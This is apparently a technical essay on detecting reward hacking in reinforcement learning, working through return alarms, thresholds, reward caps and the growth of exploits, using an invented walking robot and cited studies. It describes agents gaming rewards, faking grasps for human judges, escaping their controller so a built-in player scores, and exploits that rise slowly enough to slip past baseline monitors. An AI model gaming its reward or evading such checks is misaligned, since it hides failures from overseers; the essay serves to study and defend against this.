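On the 2,156 episodes that experts labelled, the combined system had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, had a precision of 70.1% and a recall of 64.5%. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats an episode as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

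The experts found exploits in 21.3% of the episodes, or about 459. The system's precision and recall imply that it caught about 375 of these and also flagged about 103 of the 1,697 honest episodes, a false alarm rate of 6%. If only 2% of episodes were exploited, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, precision would drop from 78% to about 21%.

Shihab and colleagues also report that a stricter confidence threshold raises precision to roughly 85–90% and lowers recall to 65–70%. At the midpoints of those ranges, false alarms on these episodes would fall from 103 to about 44, sparing the team about 60 unnecessary reviews, but missed exploits would rise from 84 to about 149.

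These results are of limited use for a return alarm because the first two detectors need the true reward, which an engineer usually doesn't have during training. Those two detectors also contributed the most to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. When the researchers removed one detector at a time, removing either one of these lowered the score from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing the return alarm lowered it only to 0.79. For the physics tasks, the true objective was energy efficiency, so an agent that ran fast but wasted energy could count as exploiting its reward without using any simulator bug.

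Most of the labels came from the detectors. For 13,091 of the 15,247 episodes, the researchers counted an episode as exploited if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and calculate precision and recall only from the expert labels. The finding that most exploits emerge gradually may still depend partly on the detectors' labels.

The paper also shows signs of carelessness. One citation is an unfilled question mark, and a reference dated 2017 has a preprint number from 2019. The system's AUROC is 0.808 in the tables but 0.863 in a figure caption. The paper describes one comparison method as trained on 2,156 honest episodes, but about 459 of those contained exploits. If the method did train on all of them, masking may have made it look worse than it should.

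All these figures come from the July 2025 version of the paper. A revision appeared in January 2026 under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. I would use the original figures as a rough guide to how well such detectors work, but not to set a threshold.

Measuring recall also requires someone to review the episodes that no detector flagged. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, people reviewed only the flagged solutions and assumed that the rest were honest. This gives a sound count of false alarms but only a minimum for the number of exploits. A robotics team can do better by watching a random sample of unflagged episodes. Even if they watch 100 and find nothing, up to about 3% of the unflagged episodes could still contain an exploit, since at that rate a sample of 100 would miss every exploit about 5%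 of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For the robot, that could be as many as 600 episodes.

### Honest breakthroughs

The robot's false alarms have so far come from luck, because its honest average has stayed at 1,000. In real training, honest breakthroughs are likely to cause many more. Suppose the robot learns a better gait halfway through training, without using the flaw, and its average rises to 1,150. About 6.7% of its later episodes then exceed 1,300, and total false alarms rise from 27 to about 680.

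Genuine gains can be much larger than this. The cube-stacking arms in *Reverse to Advance* went from almost constant failure to almost constant success in a single round of training. A threshold high enough not to flag that gain would also miss almost any exploit. Comparing the arms with honest runs at the same stage of training would help only if those runs improved as sharply at about the same time.

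Waiting for more evidence removes some false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for network security, where acting on every signal is expensive. For the robot, an engineer could wait until two checkpoints in a row exceed a threshold that checkpoints without an exploit cross by chance 2.3% of the time. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, two in a row would cross it by chance only about 0.05% of the time. But a better gait also lasts, so it would trigger this alarm as easily as an exploit would. It would also trigger an alarm based on a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations over many checkpoints.

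But such a breakthrough doesn't have to take much time to review. After the better gait appears, every checkpoint's mean is about 15 standard errors above the old baseline, so the alarm fires every time. An engineer needs to investigate only the first alarm. If the gait is legitimate, its returns can become the new baseline.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Shihab and colleagues suggest favouring precision in autonomous systems, where false alarms are disruptive. This makes sense if an alarm stops a working machine, but during training a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. An engineer who can roughly estimate the harm from each kind of error can use those estimates to calculate the threshold.

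Suppose a false alarm costs four hours of reviewing and a missed exploit costs 80 hours of retraining. One run in ten uses the foot-contact flaw in every episode, which adds 200 points. The engineer compares each run's mean with five honest runs, and as before the difference has a variance of 6,000 and a standard deviation of about 77. If returns follow bell curves, the cheapest threshold is

1,000 + g/2 + (σ²/g) × ln(h × F / (e × M)),

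where g is the exploit's gain, σ² is the variance, h and e are the shares of honest and exploited runs, and F and M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. At this threshold, the expected cost of ignoring a run equals the expected cost of reviewing it. Here it comes to

1,100 + 30 × ln(0.9 × 4 / (0.1 × 80)) ≈ 1,076.

The table compares this with other policies over 100 runs. It leaves out the time spent reviewing runs that do use the exploit and assumes that reviewers always recognise the flaw.

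| Policy | False alarms | Missed exploits | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | 10 | 800 |
| Three standard deviations (1,232) | 0.1 | 6.6 | 530 |
| Cheapest threshold (1,076) | 15 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Review every run | 90 | 0 | 360 |

The usual rule of three standard deviations leads to five times the loss of the best threshold, because it misses more exploits to avoid false alarms that do little harm. At a threshold of 1,076, about six in ten alarms are false, which is a worthwhile tradeoff when a missed exploit does so much more harm than a false alarm.

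An engineer doesn't know the exploit's gain or frequency in advance, so they have to try several guesses. For a 40-point exploit that is just as common and just as harmful if missed, the formula gives a threshold of about 900, which is below the honest average. The alarm would then flag nine honest runs in ten, and reviewing every run would take little extra work.

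## Exploits with plausible scores

A threshold catches only the exploits that push the return past it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) proposes a tripwire of this kind, which shuts an AI down if it scores much higher than expected, on the assumption that it is modifying its reward directly. That would stop the cartwheeling cheetah, but many exploits never produce such a high score. The gain may be small, or the reward may have a maximum that the intended behavior also reaches. The exploit may also replace intended behavior that scored nearly as high, or occur in only a few episodes.

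### Small gains

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players without needing to finish the race.

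Agents often beat people at video games by far more than 20%, so the score alone looked like good racing. For the invented robot, a 20% gain is 200 points, and a threshold of 1,300 misses five out of six episodes with that gain.

A better baseline would have exposed the boat's exploit, though. OpenAI also reports that circling scored more than is possible by completing the course normally. An engineer who had added up the points available to a boat that finishes would have seen the agent exceed that total.

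*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from machine learning researchers, describes agents that earned reward for damaging enemy health or shields in the strategy game StarCraft II. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and then hit them again. Comparing the total damage with the enemies' starting health and shields might catch this exploit. If the total is much higher, something is wrong, although shields also regenerate a little in an honest fight.

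Ceilings work in these cases because the exploit scores more than honest play can. The robot's ceiling is 1,600 and its honest average is 1,000, so an exploit can add up to 600 points to an average episode without exceeding the ceiling.

### Gains from simulator errors

A policy can exploit a simulator that has no outright bug. Every simulator gets some mass, friction or delay slightly wrong, and training favours policies that score higher because of these errors. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate of performance the simulation optimization bias.

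They consider training on n simulators with randomly drawn physical settings and keeping the policy with the best average return across them. The bias is

b = E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0.

θ is the policy's parameters, ξ is a simulator's settings, J is the expected return and Ĵₙ is its average over the n simulators. E averages over the random draws. The first term is the winning policy's training score, averaged over many possible sets of simulators. The second is the best score any policy could earn across the whole range of settings.

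The bias can't be negative, because on any set of simulators the winner scores at least as well as the truly best policy. Averaged over many sets, the best policy's score equals its true value, so the winner's average score must be at least that high. Drawing more simulators shrinks the bias, but in a toy problem about limiting how high a catapult throws someone who might be on Mars or Venus, it was still about 0.9 m with 30 draws.

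Suppose every gait of the invented robot would truly earn 1,000 points, but the simulator adds a random error to each gait's score, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If training tries ten gaits and keeps the one that scores highest, its expected score is 1,031. With 1,000 gaits it is 1,065. These figures are only a rough guide, because real training adjusts one gait gradually instead of drawing many independently. The overestimate is a modest exploit that nobody could trace to a single flaw. Comparing runs wouldn't reveal it either, because other seeds trained in the same simulator would gain about as much.

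Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's settings solved the task in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two of the ball trials (40 per policy) and in every pole trial (10 per policy). Policies trained on varied simulators mostly worked.

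It's hard to know how much of this was exploitation. In simulation, the policies that failed were also more sensitive to changes in ball mass, friction and delay. They may have gained points from the simulator's errors, or they may never have been trained with other settings. In either case, the simulated returns didn't indicate that these policies would fail.

Learned simulators are more prone to such exploits because a neural network can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. In the pilot for *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, policies from three rebuilt simulators earned returns of 3.79, 3.95 and 5.13 in their own simulators but fell in every episode when tested in a separate physics model. The policy that fell in only 10% of its physics episodes had earned 2.07 in its simulator.

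The recording used to train the rebuilt simulators contained no falls, and at most 0.2% of the simulators' imagined episodes ended in a fall. The failed policies were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as a trusted policy was.

A return of 5.13 next to one of 2.07 is a less obvious warning than it might seem. The other simulator subtracted a penalty for uncertain predictions from the reward and the rebuilt simulators did not, which may explain part of the gap. A team with only one simulator also wouldn't have the 2.07 for comparison.

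### Faked successes

When the reward has a maximum, a faked success can earn exactly as much as a real one. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. One version of the reward paid the following at each step:

- 0.125 when the fingers were close to the brick;
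- 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table;
- 1 when the bricks were stacked.

The team intended the middle reward for grasping, assuming the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. While designing the reward, they found an agent flipping the brick instead, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Presumably that point rose when the brick turned over.

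Episodes lasted 150 steps, so an agent that collected the grasping reward throughout would earn 0.25 × 150 = 37.5, whether it held the brick or had found a way to fake the height. Policies that stacked reliably averaged over 100. The flipping agent's return would therefore have looked like that of an agent that had learned to grasp and then got stuck. Popov and colleagues also saw agents get stuck at grasping without exploiting the reward, when they rewarded reaching, grasping and stacking but gave no guidance in between. They mention the flipping in half a sentence and give no returns for it, so this comparison is based on the reward table.

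A person judging the robot can make the same mistake. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on its predictions as a reward. The best-known failure of this method appears in OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), not in the paper's main text. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

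If the clips look the same to the judges, the learned reward can't tell a real grasp from a fake one. It also gives an alarm very little to work with. The network models the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so human choices don't determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. If a team keeps updating that scale during training, an agent that fakes every grasp could average about zero, and so could one that makes every grasp.

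The judge for newer robots may be a vision-language model, an AI that can answer questions about video. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used one that watched each episode and gave a reward of 1 if it judged that the robot had succeeded and 0 if not. On clips of a simulated arm moving a can, it passed every finished attempt but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. In a task that required fitting a nut onto a peg, training with such a judge raised the predicted reward, but the arm never succeeded.

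A perfect robot would get the highest possible return every time, so no return can be an outlier here. A rising average also looks like normal improvement. If the judge erred as often on the agent's own attempts as on those clips, an arm that never finished the task would start with an apparent success rate of 26%. Training would then favour whichever unfinished positions the judge passed most often.

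Gumbsch and colleagues made the judge stricter by having a second model rewrite its instructions. The stricter judge stopped passing unfinished clips, but it also rejected 31.2% of the finished ones. Policies trained with the stricter judges still did better in simulation. On a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, the success rate was 20% higher after about 100 episodes.

A learned simulator can produce false successes even when the judge is accurate. According to *PAVXploreRL* (2026), an earlier simulator for robot arms, Ctrl-World, often predicted success when the same policy failed in the real world from the same starting image. Returns measured inside such a simulator would count these failures as successes, so an alarm that monitors returns would miss them.

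### Exploits that replace honest work

An exploit changes the return by the points it earns minus the points the agent gives up to use it. Suppose the foot-contact flaw earns the robot 200 points per episode, but hitting the floor at the right angle slows its legs and loses it 190. Its average return rises to 1,010, one standard error above normal. Training still reinforces the new gait because the net change is positive. Without the flaw, that gait would earn only 810. If the slower legs lost the robot 200 points instead, the proxy return would stay flat while the true reward fell.

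Dharna and colleagues describe an extreme example from early experiments with the same StarCraft battles. Rewards were going up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, then took over and produced returns that looked like a competent player's. The account comes from a researcher's recollection and has no figures, but it's a clear case in which only watching the agents could reveal what was happening.

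The aim of the game NetHack is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that researchers usually train them on the game score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of going deeper. A designer would also expect a high score from an agent making progress through the dungeon.

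A walking reward can give a higher return to a policy that stands still than to one that walks. In the main experiment of *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, policies from two heavily compressed simulators stood still and ignored every command, yet averaged returns of 9.9 and 9.7 in a separate physics model. Policies from a lightly compressed simulator did some walking but fell in 38% of episodes, and averaged 9.4. The project later introduced a score based on following the commanded speed and direction. Standing still scored 0.069, while the two walking policies scored 0.249 and 0.532.

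### Rare exploits

An exploit that occurs in only a few episodes barely moves the average. If an exploit adds 200 points to 2% of the robot's episodes, a checkpoint's expected mean rises by 0.02 × 200 = 4, less than half a standard error. The standard deviation of episode returns rises only from 100 to about 104. A batch of 100 episodes contains two with the exploit on average, and 13% of batches contain none.

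The highest score in the batch doesn't help much either. Among 100 episodes without the exploit, the highest score is typically about 1,250, so an exploited episode that scores 1,200 often isn't the best in its batch. The engineer would need about 5,600 episodes for the 4-point rise to equal three standard errors.

The exploit is fairly easy to find in individual episode returns, but an engineer who watched only checkpoint means would probably miss it. Over all 200 checkpoints, about 400 episodes contain the exploit. A return threshold of 1,300 flags about 63 of them and 26 episodes without it, so about seven in ten alarms are real.

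This advantage disappears when the gain is also small, but grows when the gain is large. An exploit worth 4,000 points in one episode out of 1,000 adds the same 4 points to the average, and any of the usual thresholds would flag that episode. But an evaluation batch of 100 episodes has less than a 10% chance of including such an episode, so it makes sense to run the alarm on training episodes too.

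Some exploits are rare because only a skilled agent can trigger them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) builds such exploits into simulated control tasks. In one, based on sensor failures in legged robots, an agent moving forward faster than 3.5 gets a bonus of ten times the contact force when that force exceeds 400. In another, a cheetah running faster than 6 gets a point for every millimetre its front tip is below zero height, once the tip has dropped far enough.

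The contact-force bonus adds at least 4,000 points in a single step, so anyone watching individual returns would notice it. But an agent can't trigger it until it can run fast enough. Early checkpoints are therefore a fairly clean baseline, though they are weak evidence of what the agent will do once it runs well.

### What a cap stops

As well as watching for high returns, a team can cap the reward to limit the benefit of extreme scores. Amodei and colleagues suggested caps mainly as a defence against strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Suppose a strange gait has one chance in 10,000 of breaking the simulator and scoring 10 million, and otherwise scores nothing. Its expected return is 1,000, the same as normal walking. With a cap of 1,600 per episode, its expected return falls to 0.16, so training would not favour it.

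They also warned that the cap might have to apply to the total reward, not to each step. In the boat race, each target is worth an ordinary number of points, so a limit on single steps wouldn't affect an agent that hits targets over and over. Designers could cap the total at the score of a perfect race, but circling the lagoon could then earn just as much, and the agent would still have no reason to leave.

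For other exploits, a limit on each step works better. The robot gains 40 points from 20 steps at 3 m/s. Capping each step at the physical limit of 1.6 would cut that gain to 20 × 0.6 = 12 points, while capping the total at 1,600 normally leaves all 40.

Neither cap helps with the cleaning robot that closes its eyes or with the flipped brick, because the fake reward is the same size as the real one. The caps also miss any other gain that keeps the total within the limit. If an honest episode would earn x and the limit is L, an exploit can add up to L − x points before the cap removes anything. At a limit of 1,300, the robot can add 300 points to an average episode and keep them all.

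Lowering the limit removes more of the gain, but it also removes legitimate progress. The table shows how much the robot's average return still rises after capping each episode's total, assuming the change affects every episode and returns otherwise vary as before.

| Change | No cap | Cap at 1,300 | Cap at 1,200 | Cap at 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-point exploit | 40 | 40 | 39 | 31 |
| 200-point exploit | 200 | 192 | 161 | 100 |
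| 500-point exploit | 500 | 299 | 201 | 108 |
| Better gait, worth 150 points | 150 | 147 | 131 | 89 |

A cap of 1,100 removes half of the gain from the 200-point exploit, about 40% of the gain from the better gait, and less than a quarter of the gain from the 40-point exploit. All four changes still raise the average return, so training would favour each of them over the old gait.

An outlier filter has the same problem. It removes whole episodes above the limit from the training data instead of trimming their reward, though some methods discard only individual surprising steps. With a limit of 1,300, it would remove 16% of the episodes with the 200-point exploit, and the rest would still average about 1,171. With a limit of 1,100, it would remove the highest-scoring 69% of the episodes with the better gait.

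A team that caps the reward should also log the uncapped return. If the alarm uses the capped figure and the cap is at or below the alarm's threshold, the alarm can never fire.

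## Exploits that grow slowly over training

Training makes higher-reward behaviour more frequent, so an exploit that starts in one episode out of a thousand may not stay rare. If it becomes common between one checkpoint and the next, the average return jumps, and a return alarm can detect that. But if it spreads over a hundred checkpoints, the average return rises only slightly from one to the next, and a baseline computed from recent checkpoints rises with it.

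### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose the invented robot uses the foot-contact flaw in a share p of its episodes. The simplest model of how p changes is the replicator equation, which biologists use for natural selection. A behaviour's share grows in proportion to its current share multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives equations of this type for language models trained on unreliable rewards.

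If the exploit earns g points more than honest walking, the average return is pg above the honest return. The exploit therefore beats the average by (1 − p)g, which gives

dp/dt = k p (1 − p),

where k is g times a constant that depends on the size of the training updates. In this model the odds, p/(1 − p), grow exponentially, so the time to go from a share p₀ to a share p₁ is

t = (1/k) × [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))].

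The table follows the 200-point exploit from a share of 0.1%, with k = 0.05 per training step.

| Training step | Episodes with the exploit | Robot's average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 46 | 1% | 1,002 |
| 94 | 10% | 1,020 |
| 138 | 50% | 1,100 |
| 182 | 90% | 1,180 |
| 230 | 99% | 1,198 |

The average rises by only 20 points over the first 94 steps, which is two standard errors for a 100-episode batch, and then by 160 points over the next 88 steps.

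A smaller exploit grows more slowly in this model because k is proportional to g. For the 40-point exploit, k is 0.01, and reaching half of all episodes takes about 690 steps, compared with 138 for the 200-point exploit. The average return rises fastest at the halfway point, by gk/4 points per step. That is 2.5 points for the 200-point exploit and 0.1 for the 40-point one, so an exploit one fifth the size raises the return at 1/25 of the peak rate.

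The halfway point depends only logarithmically on the starting share, so raising that share tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, moves the halfway point from step 138 to step 92. Halving k with a 0.1% start delays it to step 276.

Real training algorithms may keep an exploit rare for longer than this. In the version that Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO, an algorithm widely used on language models, the term p(1 − p) is squared. One factor arises because training rarely samples a rare behaviour, and the other because a small change in the network's internal scores hardly changes a probability that is already close to zero. If the reward gap stays constant, the exploit's rise from a 0.1% share to 1% takes about 89% of the time it needs to go from 0.1% to 50%, compared with a third in the simpler model. The return would stay flat for a long stretch and then surge.

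### When the baseline rises too

Comparing each checkpoint with the few before it is a natural way to allow for honest learning. Suppose the robot's exploit spreads evenly over all 200 checkpoints, adding 1 point to the average at each one, and the alarm compares every checkpoint with the mean of the previous ten. Those ten are between 1 and 10 points lower, so the expected gap is 5.5 points. The new checkpoint has a standard error of 10 and the mean of ten checkpoints has one of 10/√10, so the standard error of the gap is

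√(10² + 10²/10) ≈ 10.5.

An alarm that fires at three standard errors needs a gap of about 31.5 points. If returns rise steadily by 1 point per checkpoint, the average gap stays the same distance below that threshold, however long the rise lasts. Each comparison has a 0.67% chance of triggering the alarm, compared with 0.13% without an exploit. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 50 checkpoints is 28%, compared with 6.5% without the exploit.

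Over all 200 checkpoints the chances are 74% and 24%, so the alarm will probably fire at some point. But the next checkpoint will almost certainly be back within the normal range, so the slightly high one will look like a fluke and an engineer will have little reason to investigate. By the end the robot averages 1,200.

A longer window absorbs less of the rise. The table assumes the rise has already lasted at least as long as the window.

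| Checkpoints in the baseline | Expected gap | Chance of an alarm in 50 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 3 | 15% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 28% |
| 20 | 10.5 | 70% |
| 40 | 20.5 | over 99% |

Spacing the comparisons further apart has a similar effect. If the engineer uses only every fifth checkpoint, the exploit gains 5 points between comparisons, the expected gap is 27.5 points, and the chance of an alarm over the same stretch of training rises from 28% to about 99%.

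A baseline fixed before the rise began works even better, because the gap between it and the current return keeps growing. If the baseline is the mean of ten clean checkpoints, the alarm will more likely than not fire within 20 checkpoints of the start of the rise, and it is almost certain to fire within 50.

The drawback of all these changes is that they make the alarm just as likely to flag a gait that genuinely improves by 1 point per checkpoint as an exploit.

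Robust statistics such as the median help when a few exploited episodes contaminate a baseline, but they don't help when returns rise steadily, because no checkpoint in the window is an outlier. If the return rises by one point per checkpoint, the median and mean of the previous ten checkpoints are both 5.5 points below the new one.

Network security researchers met this problem in detectors that look for unusual traffic. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector for large backbone networks that each week relearned what normal traffic looked like, using only the traffic it had not flagged. Someone planning an attack could therefore send slowly increasing amounts of extra traffic. The detector treated most of it as normal and learned from it, so the next week it tolerated slightly more.

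Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) report in an earlier abstract on the same detector, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, that traffic growing by 5% a week for three weeks raised the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 50%. Filtering did little against slow growth in the 2009 experiments, where the detector rejected only around 5% of the added traffic each week under the three slower schedules. Under the fastest schedule, 15% growth a week, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month it had adapted and its rejection rate fell to the level of the others.

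These experiments used simulated traffic that was stable from week to week. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real traffic but found that it changed too much for the detector to work consistently. They point out that a detector has trouble telling harmless drift from deliberate contamination. The problem is worse for a detector monitoring a robot in training, because the robot's returns are supposed to rise.

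Results for other detectors are mixed. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar weakness in systems that estimate distances between computers on a network. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested a regularly retrained neural network that monitored an industrial plant, and the network withstood all ten attempts at contamination. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) then found that such detectors could be compromised.

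In the network cases, an adversary picks a pace slow enough to avoid detection. Nobody picks the pace of the robot's exploit, so it may well be fast enough to catch. But a slow exploit can shift the baseline without an adversary, as long as it raises the return by less than the alarm can distinguish from noise.

### Onsets measured in language models

Testing the growth model requires knowing how often the agent uses the exploit at every training step. In some recent experiments on language models, researchers measured this by building the flaw into the reward themselves.

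In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called CHERRL. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to follow written instructions or answer health questions, and a larger model judged its answers. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 when an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a fixed layout. The researchers logged the score with and without the bonus to separate the exploit from real improvement.

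They define onset as the first step at which the average bonus per answer and the share of top-scoring answers that have the feature each pass a threshold. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The last column of the table gives the earliest and latest results.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over 12 threshold pairs |
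|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

In two other runs, the model never learned the exploit. The researchers suspect that these runs were too short, because the rewarded feature was so rare in those tasks that the model would have needed much more training to find it.

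Exploits began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. During the first 60 steps, the odds that an answer to an instruction contained the rewarded words were slightly higher for successful answers than for failed ones. The odds of self-praise were about half as high for successful answers as for failed ones, and that exploit began about 360 steps later. Presumably ordinary training was already making the words more common before the bonus had much influence. For the robot, a flaw that happens to need the same foot angle as a good gait is likely to spread early, mixed in with real progress.

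Four of the six ranges are only 4 to 14 steps wide, which is consistent with sudden onset but also with the growth model. The thresholds for the average bonus correspond to 16% and 24% of answers earning it, and at k = 0.05 the share climbs from 16% to 24% in about 10 steps. The fixed layout took 142 steps, which would make k about 0.004. An exploit can therefore stay at a low level for hundreds of steps and still cross any reasonable threshold within a dozen.

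The model predicts the effect of bonus size less accurately. If k were proportional to the reward advantage, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 should have made the exploit spread more than three times as fast. But the share of answers with the fixed layout rose from 20% to 30% in about 140 steps with every bonus tested. The share of health answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 29 steps with a bonus of 0.3, 18 with 0.5 and 20 with 1.0.

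Onset came earlier with a larger bonus. As the bonus increased, onset moved from step 133 to 91 to 70 for the words in health answers, and from step 316 to 301 to 262 for the layout. Even the shift for the words is smaller than the model predicts, since the bonus more than tripled while onset came only about twice as early.

Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the growth rates to how hard each feature is to produce. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the fixed layout in 66% of attempts and the others in 95% or more.

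CHERRL's training algorithm, GRPO, may also contribute. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, and a common exploit with a large bonus increases that standard deviation. If the robot exploits the flaw in 1% of episodes, raising the gain from 200 to 400 points makes the standardised advantage 1.9 times as large. If it does so in half of them, the same increase makes the advantage only 1.3 times as large, because the returns are much more spread out. A bigger gain would therefore speed up the early phase much more than the later one, which is roughly the pattern in CHERRL.

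So a modest exploit can still spread quickly. The 40-point version of the robot's flaw might spread nearly as fast as the 200-point version, though it would raise the average return by only a fifth as much.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a few examples of an exploit can be enough to start it. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on about 15,600 example answers, of which only 1.2% exploited the reward. The models still almost never exploited the reward when reinforcement learning began, but they learned to do so within 100 steps. Two of them peaked at rates between 80% and 90% during training. Most off-the-shelf models that hadn't trained on such examples did not learn the exploit.

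When the share of bad examples was larger, the exploit appeared earlier, as the growth model predicts for a higher starting rate. The final rate was also higher, which the model can't explain. With a constant k, the rate of any exploit that earns more reward than honest work eventually approaches 100%, whatever its starting rate.

The largest set of runs comes from Deng and colleagues' SimHack project, which found that onset varied between repeated runs. In 325 runs, they trained two small language models to write code, using 33 combinations of settings, which they call recipes. In most runs, the model could define its own tests and then pass them, and in the rest it could write code that only returned the right answers to the examples in the question.

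They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole, which is later than CHERRL's onset. For the robot, the average at that point would be 1,100, ten standard errors above a fixed honest baseline, so an engineer with such a baseline should have received an alarm well before then.

Runs of the same recipe had quite different onsets. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues split ten runs into two groups of five and used one group to predict the median onset of the other. The prediction was off by 24% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that put the questions most prone to exploitation last. The error was zero for a recipe with a lower learning rate, presumably because most of its runs never reached the halfway mark and their onset was therefore recorded as the final step.

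Chance probably matters most at the beginning. If an exploit occurs in one episode out of a thousand and each training update uses 100 episodes, about nine updates out of ten contain no example of it and can't reinforce it directly. One run may have two examples in its first few updates while another goes 20 updates without any. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per question could make onset earlier, which fits this explanation.

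A higher rate of exploitation before training didn't always mean an earlier onset either. This is less surprising because onset in the growth model depends on the logarithm of the starting rate, so a tenfold difference in that rate shifts onset by only 46 steps at k = 0.05. The order of the questions also changed how fast the exploit grew. Starting with easy questions led to earlier onset than many other orders, perhaps because the hard questions were then grouped at the end, where the model had few correct answers to compete with the exploit.

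SimHack is a small simulator that learns from reference runs how reinforcing an answer to one question changes the model's behaviour on others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11%, less than half the error of predictions based on five real runs of the same recipe. They then used it to choose four question orders, and in real training the onset came 97% later on average than with four ordinary orders. A robotics team could try the same approach, but it would first need a way to label each episode as exploited or honest, and a team that can already do that has less need of a return alarm.

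### Robots and sudden exploits

CHERRL, *Countdown-Code* and SimHack all use language models, so their step counts shouldn't be applied to a walking robot. The closest evidence from simulated robots is Shihab and colleagues' finding that most exploits emerge gradually, but that finding has the labelling problems described earlier.

The growth model doesn't depend on language, since it needs only an update that makes higher-reward behaviour more frequent. But it treats the exploit as either present in an episode or absent, which suits a blessing in an answer better than a gait that can change by a fraction of a degree at a time.

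Suppose the angle at which the robot's feet land varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and the flaw is triggered by landings at least 9 degrees steeper than that average. About 0.13% of landings trigger it. If the average becomes 3 degrees steeper, 2.3% do, and if it becomes 6 degrees steeper, 16% do. The first 3-degree shift could come entirely from a genuine improvement in the gait, and it would make landings that trigger the flaw 17 times as common before training had reinforced them.

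An episode contains many landings, so in this version almost every episode soon includes a little of the exploit. The exploit then grows within each episode instead of spreading from one episode to the next. The returns never split into high and low clusters, and the temporary increase in their spread that could have warned an engineer may not appear either, which leaves only a slow rise in the average.

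Exploits that depend on skill can appear much faster. An agent may improve steadily for most of its training, then move fast enough to trigger an exploit like the contact-force bonus in *Modification-Considering Value Learning* and gain thousands of points at once.

A tipping point is another possible cause. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a language model whose answers an automatic checker either accepts or rejects. They follow q, the share of accepted answers that are in fact wrong. With some simplification, their result is

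dq/dt = q (1 − q) × (a + bq),

multiplied by a positive factor that depends on how many answers the checker accepts. The term bq is never negative. It grows with q because wrong answers make up more of what training reinforces as they become more common. The term a can have either sign. It is positive if learning to give right answers also favours the wrong ones that pass, and negative if it works against them.

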